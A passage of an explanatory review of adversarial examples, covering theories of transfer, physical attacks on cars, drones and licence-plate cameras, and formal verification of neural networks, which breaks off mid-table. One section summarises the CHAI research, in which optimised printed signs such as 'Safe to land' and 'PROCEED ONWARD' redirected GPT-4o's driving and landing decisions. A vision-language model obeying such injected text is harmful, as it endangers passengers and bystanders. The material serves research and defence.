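Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation that covers transfer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so its sign tends to match the right class. A useful feature is non-robust if that average becomes negative when an attacker can change each image within the perturbation set. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. On this view, an attack works by reversing patterns that really do predict the class.

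Their main experiment went as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. Take each training image, say a dog, choose another class, say "cat", and make a small adversarial change that pushes the network towards "cat".
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

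If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible objects would call real dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.

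| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with considerable robustness to adversarial examples, so the data must play some part in the vulnerability.

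According to this theory, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar data pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

### The replies

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. Two initially sceptical respondents, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, and no attempt at replication failed, according to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

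Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attacks had added faint traces of ordinary, robust features to the images. A linear model limited to provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly relabelled set, so leakage explains some of the result from that set. It reached only 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule set, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the fixed-rule set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower than the result from the randomly relabelled set.

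Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He designed an attack that fooled one network while ten others still classified the image correctly. It succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the attacks transferred to a new network, against 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on correct labels, against 23.7% with PGD. It had instead learned to recognise the visible objects and apply the false labelling rule. The black and white images support a similar conclusion, since overfitting to wrong labels is enough to create adversarial examples there.

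Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also pointed out that a new network learns nothing from attacks that don't transfer, as their theory predicts. That seems right, and the title of the original paper overstates its argument.

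Another respondent, Eric Wallace, found that a network can also learn to classify real images from another network's mistakes, or from that network's labels for unrelated pictures. The relabelling experiment is therefore surprising partly because of how much one network can learn from another's outputs. Later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examined the theory across several ways of training networks, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separated attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

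### Too many concepts in too little space

A newer explanation looks at how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with m numbers has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than m concepts if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If concept i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of concept j is

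aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over all the other concepts i

Interference is the sum of what other active concepts add to the reading for one concept. It is usually small because few concepts are active in any one image, but an attacker can slightly activate many at once. If 100 concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat".

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change to the input. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the changes that PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect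 match). Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores, and measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

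Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a realistic network, so in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure. If they are right, it would help explain why robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary images, since networks with less superposition have room for fewer concepts.

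The superposition and non-robust features explanations are partly compatible, since both attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to shared structure in the data. But Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each network stores it. No single explanation accounts for all the results so far.

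### Are people fooled too?

Adversarial examples would look less like a defect of neural networks if human vision had the same weakness. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some images carried an adversarial pattern aimed at the wrong choice. Others carried the same pattern upside down, which has the same magnitude but almost no effect on networks. People made more errors when the pattern was the right way up. When neither answer was correct, as with an aeroplane in the cat-or-dog task, the pattern also biased their choice. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object.

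Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, for example an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Even with changes of two brightness steps out of 255, people chose the copy altered towards the class they were asked about slightly more often than chance. In one experiment they did so on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to create the alterations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

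So people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, but far more weakly, and slightly preferring one omelette image over another is very different from seeing a cat. Two other studies disagree about stranger images, such as static that networks label as objects. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict the machine's label, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for superficial cues and the answer options.

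All these experiments rely on attacks transferred from networks, because nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Alternatively, the brain's many feedback connections, which the networks in their study lacked, may make it more robust. The evidence does not settle which is true.

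### A difference in the question, not in the image

Adversarial examples differ from ordinary misclassifications because an attacker can choose the error closest to a clean image, use it repeatedly and often transfer it to other networks. Ford and colleagues are right that they need not be a separate kind of error. In the two-dimensional slices they drew through the space of images, an error found by PGD often lay in the same region as one found by random noise, and differed only in being closer to the clean image.

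Their formula implies that cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a billion makes accidental failures ten million times rarer but moves a flat boundary only 2.6 times farther from the input. A developer could therefore make a network very reliable in random noise while making it only slightly harder to attack.

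## Do these attacks work on real cameras and vehicles?

An attacker who sticks a pattern on a road sign has less control over the network's input than one who uploads a file and can set every pixel value. The pixel values from the sign also depend on the printer, the weather, the lens and the position of the car. Some attacks work despite this variation, and a few have worked against products on sale, but a high success rate in the laboratory has been a poor predictor of success on the road.

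### What a printed attack has to survive

The camera's image of a sign changes greatly with distance. A stop sign 75 cm wide, seen through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 150 pixels wide at 5 metres but only 15 pixels wide at 50 metres, where the fine detail of a pattern disappears. Viewing angle, shadow, glare and motion blur also change the image, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. The attack also has to work repeatedly, because a car travelling at 30 mph takes just under four seconds to cover the last 50 metres, which at 20 frames per second gives the network about 75 chances to recognise the sign.

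A change of one brightness step, like the one in the panda image, would not survive any of this. One remedy is to optimise the pattern for many views at once, which Athalye and colleagues named expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker looks for

max over δ of [ average over t in T of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ]

where T is a collection of transformations, such as rotations and changes of distance or brightness, and t is one of them. In practice, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, averages the gradients, takes a step and draws a new batch. Suppose one pattern always works from straight ahead but only 10% of the time from each of nine other angles. Its average is 19%, so a pattern that works 70% of the time from all ten angles is far better, even though it is worse from the front. The method prepares a pattern only for the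 transformations in T. If the attacker leaves out rain, the pattern may fail when it rains.

Another remedy is the adversarial patch. The attacker changes a small area as much as they like and leaves the rest of the scene alone. If a is the pattern, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, then each pixel value becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · a

A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image, but any pixel value inside it may change by up to 255 steps. The attacked image is therefore usually far outside the 8/255 ball, and ruling out successful patch attacks requires a different proof.

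### Early demonstrations

Athalye and colleagues applied their method to solid objects by including the rendering of a textured 3D shape in the transformation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put printed stickers on stop signs to hide them from object detectors, which are networks that locate and name objects in a scene. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the original success rate as 63.5% against the detector the stickers were designed for and 18.9% against a different detector.

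In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium printed a colourful patch that hid a person from a detector when worn around the neck, as the World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) describes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one car's system in real driving conditions.

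### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues tested whether such results hold for cars in general. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading US brands and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They used three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. These were the attack by Eykholt and colleagues and later ones by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). All three had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. The original code was not public, so the team rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as the originals or better.

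Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both, which made five pairs of car and sign. The team designed each attack on two public detectors, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfers in the original papers. Jia and colleagues' attack had the best published record, with a transfer rate of 89.8% and a success against an unidentified commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations in these tests.

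Wang and colleagues suspect that one major reason is memory. They showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign, whereas ordinary object tracking typically forgets within three seconds. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because a single glimpse of the sign is enough to defeat it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has the opposite advantage and needs to work only once. If an attack works with probability x in each of m independent intervals, the chances of success over the whole approach are

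hiding a real sign: xᵐ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are about 3% and 97%. On the detector it was designed for, Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames over the last 30 metres. It hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues calculated a success rate of 6.6% for the whole approach to the sign.

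Memory does not explain the results from the cars very well, though. The car that was fooled had this kind of memory, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it. The formula also assumes that an attack's success in one interval is independent of its success in the next. A pattern that works at one moment is likely to work at the next, so real hiding attacks may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Differences between the cars' own networks and public detectors could matter as much as memory, but nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect those networks.

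The test conditions also made the attack harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it a lot of time to detect a sign. The team also never adjusted a pattern to the car being tested, whereas an attacker could buy the same model of car and keep trying. False signs remain a larger worry than hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues' attacks were transferred to unfamiliar detectors, the calculated success rate was 64.2% for a false sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the cars.

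### Signs that a model obeys

Some experimental drones and driving systems use a multimodal model to choose what to do. Because the model can read, an attacker may be able to influence it by putting up a sign with an instruction on it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find effective instructions without access to the model's weights.

1. A second language model proposes short commands, learns which ones failed, and builds a list of about ten.
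2. An optimiser tries different commands and colours on several images of the scene, keeps the combinations that worked best, and samples more like them.

The signs were tested on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and on InternVL, a smaller open model. The table shows how often each model chose the action the attacker wanted. The first two rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

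| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving decisions, recorded road images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

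In the current version of the paper, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 72.8% of the time for landing and 81.8% for driving on the images used to design the signs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* instead gives 68.1% for landing. In a flight simulator, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

For the driving figure, Burbano and colleagues pasted signs into photographs that real cars had recorded earlier and asked the model what to do, so the test involved no moving car. Only the small robot test used printed signs captured by the robot's own camera. The robot was supposed to stop behind another robot, but GPT-4o often output instructions to go on. In one explanation, the model identified moving forward as a collision risk but interpreted the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as suggesting that it was safe.

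The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing test, optimised colours with a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6.3% of the time. Phrases from the list in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising both gave the 72.8%. These percentages might be much higher or lower for newer models or ones trained for driving. A vehicle can't ignore all writing, because it may need to follow a sign held up by a road worker, so it has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, which is harder than reading it.

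### Stripes that change the distance

Stereo cameras estimate distance by comparing two images taken side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the images than a distant one, and the size of the shift, in pixels, is called the disparity:

distance = focal length × camera spacing / disparity

To find the disparity, the software looks for the shift at which the two images match best. Stripes make this ambiguous. If C(x, d) is the mismatch at pixel x for a disparity of d, and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

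C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

as Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, put it. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 match about equally well, and they correspond to 15 metres and 7.5 metres.

The University of Florida's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's group there, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The group worked with simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site. They found this weakness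 across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates, but it says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough and that ordinary fences can cause the same error by accident.

A plain repeating pattern failed in one *DepthVanish* test, where a patch 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. Xing and colleagues found that regular gaps between the repeats made patches far more effective, including against commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a texture that makes its estimated depth blend into the background. This attack worked in simulation and on images from real stereo cameras, and caused a full driving perception system to miss obstacles.

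Rampazzi's group also developed defences, one of which changes conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches. This targets the cause of the error and seems more promising than training a network on ever more examples of stripes.

### The car that a camera missed

At the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past a licence-plate camera made by Flock, whose cameras are widespread in the US. Swearingen had run about 31 million trials beforehand, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. The car was still visible in the footage, but the software reportedly failed to classify it as a car, and TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective."

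Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gave a fuller account in September, and the results were less impressive. The camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen believed that it saved a photo only when confidence was above 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the body. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

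Unlike most attacks, this one has some evidence of working against a product in use, but the evidence is a demonstration with no published success rate. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern, because covering the windows hid a familiar feature of cars. Testing a plain wrap over the same areas would have helped separate the two effects. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was a solved problem, and that the difficulty was finding one pattern that beats many.

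### How much danger is there?

Sceptics point out that a vehicle does not have to rely on a single camera. A representative of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, told Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that signs like those in *CHAI* would matter only if one vision-language-action model did all the sensing and control. Mobileye combines several models with other safeguards. In its example, a braking decision is made by majority vote among the camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A source at a self-driving company also told Ismail that no production car was yet controlled only by a vision-language model.

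Removing or covering a stop sign is simpler than an adversarial attack, and it works on human drivers as well as on every brand of car. Hiding a sign from a camera does not hide crossing traffic from a lidar.

These arguments are good for collisions with large obstacles but weaker for signs. Radar and lidar can detect a lorry but cannot normally read a printed speed limit. Wang and colleagues found 13 major brands with sign readers, and for 12 of them the official websites and manuals mentioned only the camera. Memory protects against an attack that hides a sign, but it can also preserve a false sign. Other sensors have weaknesses too. Rampazzi's group has studied ways to trick the thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles and has warned some manufacturers, according to heise's *Study*. A majority vote among three sensors fails if an attacker can fool two of them, and a small drone may have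 only stereo cameras.

The comparison with sabotage also leaves out concealment. People notice a missing stop sign and report it, but they may mistake a few odd stickers for graffiti and leave them there for weeks. Covering a car's windows does not offer the same concealment.

None of these studies and news reports describes a crash or injury from such an attack outside a test. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the sources were not surveys of accidents. For the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a sign attack copied from academic research is probably a minor risk. An attacker who can practise on the same model of car is a greater risk, and written commands will become one too if manufacturers let language models make driving decisions without an independent check.

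## How can a region of inputs be proved free of adversarial examples?

A verifier calculates with a whole set of inputs at once, whereas an attack tries inputs one at a time. The verifier computes a lower bound on the network's margin over the set. If that bound is positive, no input in the set changes the prediction. Finding a tight enough bound is easy for a very small network but can be infeasible for a large one.

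### The claim and its negation

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let B be the perturbation set, usually an L∞ ball around x. The network is robust on B if

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B and every class j other than y

The scores in the last layer are linear functions of the layer before, so a verifier can add a final layer that subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score. It then has to show that every output of this new layer stays above zero across the region. With 100 classes, there are 99 outputs.

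A toy network shows how the main methods differ. It has two classes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The true class leads the other by

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lead is 2.5 at the centre of the square and 0.5 at the corner (1, 1).

Verifiers usually work on the negation of robustness, "some x′ in B has m ≤ 0". If they find such an input, it is a counterexample and the network is not robust on B. Competition results label this outcome "SAT", for satisfiable. If they show that no such input exists, they have proved the network robust on B, and the label is "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable.

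A verifier can also fail to reach an answer. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soundness from completeness. A sound verifier reports that a network is robust on B only if it is. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. An "unknown" result is inconvenient but safe, whereas an unsound verifier can certify a network that has adversarial examples in B.

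### Why exact answers are expensive

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function and its minimum is easy to find. The toy network has two ReLUs, so there are four cases.

| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | m | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |
| on | off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
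| off | on | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| off | off | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The true minimum is 0.5, so the toy network is robust on the square. But k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, and a network with 300 of them has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations can't occur for any input, but identifying them also takes work.

A cleverer method might avoid listing the cases, but probably not for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that the problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some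 choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

A small network can encode the puzzle.

1. Give each logical variable an input between 0, for false, and 1, for true.
2. For each clause, add a ReLU that detects failure. "A or not B or C" fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false. ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven.
3. For each input x, add the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
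4. Let the output g be the sum of all these terms.

The output is never negative, and it equals zero only if the inputs encode a solution to the puzzle, so proving that g is positive everywhere means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee that every network can be verified quickly, but an individual network can still be easy to verify. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2025 three tools solved them all.

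### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for different turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. These networks do not process images, but they made a good first target because they have only five inputs.

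Katz and colleagues checked ten properties that cover whole regions of the input space instead of small balls around test points. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Engineers can write such a rule because they know what each input means. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for "all images that contain a pedestrian", so most work on vision verifies a ball around one image at a time.

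Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of program that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. On the toy network, it would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Give each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable y, and add the negated claim, y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5.
2. Ignore the rule that y = ReLU(z), and use the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to find values that satisfy everything else. It might choose x₁ = x₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 1.25.
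3. Look for a ReLU whose values disagree. Here both inputs are 0, so both outputs should be 0.
4. Change one value to repair the mismatch, and run simplex again if this breaks a linear constraint.
5. If the same ReLU needs repair too often, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.

If every case is impossible, the original claim holds. Reluplex has an advantage over listing all the combinations because it splits a ReLU only when repairs fail, and it may never need to split most ReLUs.

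The original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. The competition now runs 186 checks, testing four of the properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. It allows 116 seconds for each check. In 2025, three tools solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact approach hands the problem to software that companies use for scheduling and logistics. A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the toy network, each ReLU input z lies between −2 and 2. The rule y = ReLU(z) then becomes

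y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2a, y ≤ z + 2(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 1, the constraints force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. The solver minimises m over all the variables and returns 0.5.

This encoding is convenient because mature solvers exist for it, but it needs one whole-number variable for each ReLU that could be either on or off. König and colleagues say that both SMT and mixed-integer problems require a lot of computation. The encoding also needs limits on z in advance, and tighter limits make the solver faster, so exact methods benefit from approximate methods that produce tight limits.

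### Interval bounds

The cheapest approximate method carries a range for each number through the network. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, if the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The lower bound combines each positive weight with the smallest possible input and each negative weight with the largest. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

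In the toy network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2. These ranges give a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 on the lead m. The bound is sound, because m is never below −1.5, but it doesn't prove that m is positive.

Interval arithmetic does not track how values computed from the same inputs are related. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 0, but interval arithmetic allows both to be 2 at once, which no input can achieve.

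Such errors compound from layer to layer. If each layer made the ranges twice as wide as necessary, ten layers would make them 1,024 times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a related effect on digit classifiers with 256 units per layer by replacing some intermediate calculations in a more precise method with intervals. The final bounds agreed to about seven decimal places with two layers, but differed by up to 792 with six, where the interval-based bounds were still valid but too loose to prove anything. Intervals become much more useful if a developer uses certified training, which trains the network to suit them.

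### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN keeps more information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most zero, it is always off. Such "stable" ReLUs need no approximation, so small perturbation sets, which leave most ReLUs stable, are much easier to verify.

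CROWN starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the original inputs remain. In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. The ReLUs appear with minus signs in m, so their upper lines give a lower bound on m:

m ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel because both lines are written in terms of the same inputs. Since x₁ is at most 1, m is at least −0.5. This bound is 1 higher than the interval bound, but it is still not positive.

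The remaining error comes from the gap between each ReLU and its upper line. At z = 0, for example, the ReLU is 0 but the line is 1. Letting the variable a in the mixed-integer program take fractional values has the same effect, so it also gives −0.5.

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the lower slope α of each ReLU to improve the bound, using gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that trains a network. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops. This doesn't help in the toy network, because its bound uses only upper lines.

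Other ways to describe a set of possible values inside a network include zonotopes and star sets. Zonotopes are symmetric, many-sided shapes that track how values depend on one another. Star sets are more flexible but require the verifier to solve linear programs, according to König and colleagues. All these methods trade precision for speed, and a verifier may try a faster shape before a more precise one.

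### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. The verifier computes a quick bound and, if it is too loose to decide the question, splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each one. Here is how this works on the toy network with linear bounds.

1. The bound for the whole square is −0.5, so split on the first ReLU.
2. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is off and m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The bound is 0.5, so this part needs no further work.
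3. Where x₁ + x₂ is zero or positive, the first ReLU is on. Using the upper line for the second gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can be as low as −0.5. Split this part on the second ReLU.
4. With both ReLUs on, m = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.
5. With the first on and the second off, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5.

Every part now has a positive bound, so the proof is complete. It needed three final parts instead of the four rows in the table of cases. In a large network, one good bound can rule out counterexamples in billions of combinations. But if the bounds stay loose, each round of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, which can reach about a million after 20 rounds.

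A verifier can also split the input region, for example by cutting the range of x₁ in half. This suits ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, and halving the range of each creates 32 smaller boxes. Doing the same for all 3,072 values of a small colour image would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for images usually split ReLUs instead.

Splitting a ReLU also restricts the inputs, since the part where x₁ + x₂ is negative covers only half the square. Solving a linear program for each part would account for this restriction, but it is slow. β-CROWN instead multiplies the restriction by an adjustable nonnegative number, β, and adds the result to the bound.

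For example, suppose a verifier must find the minimum of −2x₁ − x₂ in the half of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The minimum over the whole square is −3, at the corner (1, 1), which is outside this half. The verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂), with β ≥ 0, to the function. This term is never positive in the half, so any lower bound on the new function there is also a lower bound on the original. With β = 1, the new function is −x₁, whose minimum over the square is −1. This is the exact minimum of the original function in the half, and the verifier found it without solving a linear program.

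The verifier can adjust β and the α slopes together by gradient ascent. Because each subproblem consists mostly of matrix multiplications, a graphics processor (GPU) can process thousands at once. This is the main reason the method scales much better than Reluplex, although its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It also uses cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of ReLU states, and can call a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, a competing verifier from George Mason University, borrows an idea from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records that combination and skips every later case that contains it.

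### The 2025 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. The sixth edition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended track, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each benchmark is a set of problems, each consisting of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final problems.

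A tool gained ten points for each proof or valid counterexample, gained none for an undecided problem, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. Of the seven tools in the final ranking, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN had also won every year from 2021 to 2024.

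The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on five image benchmarks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
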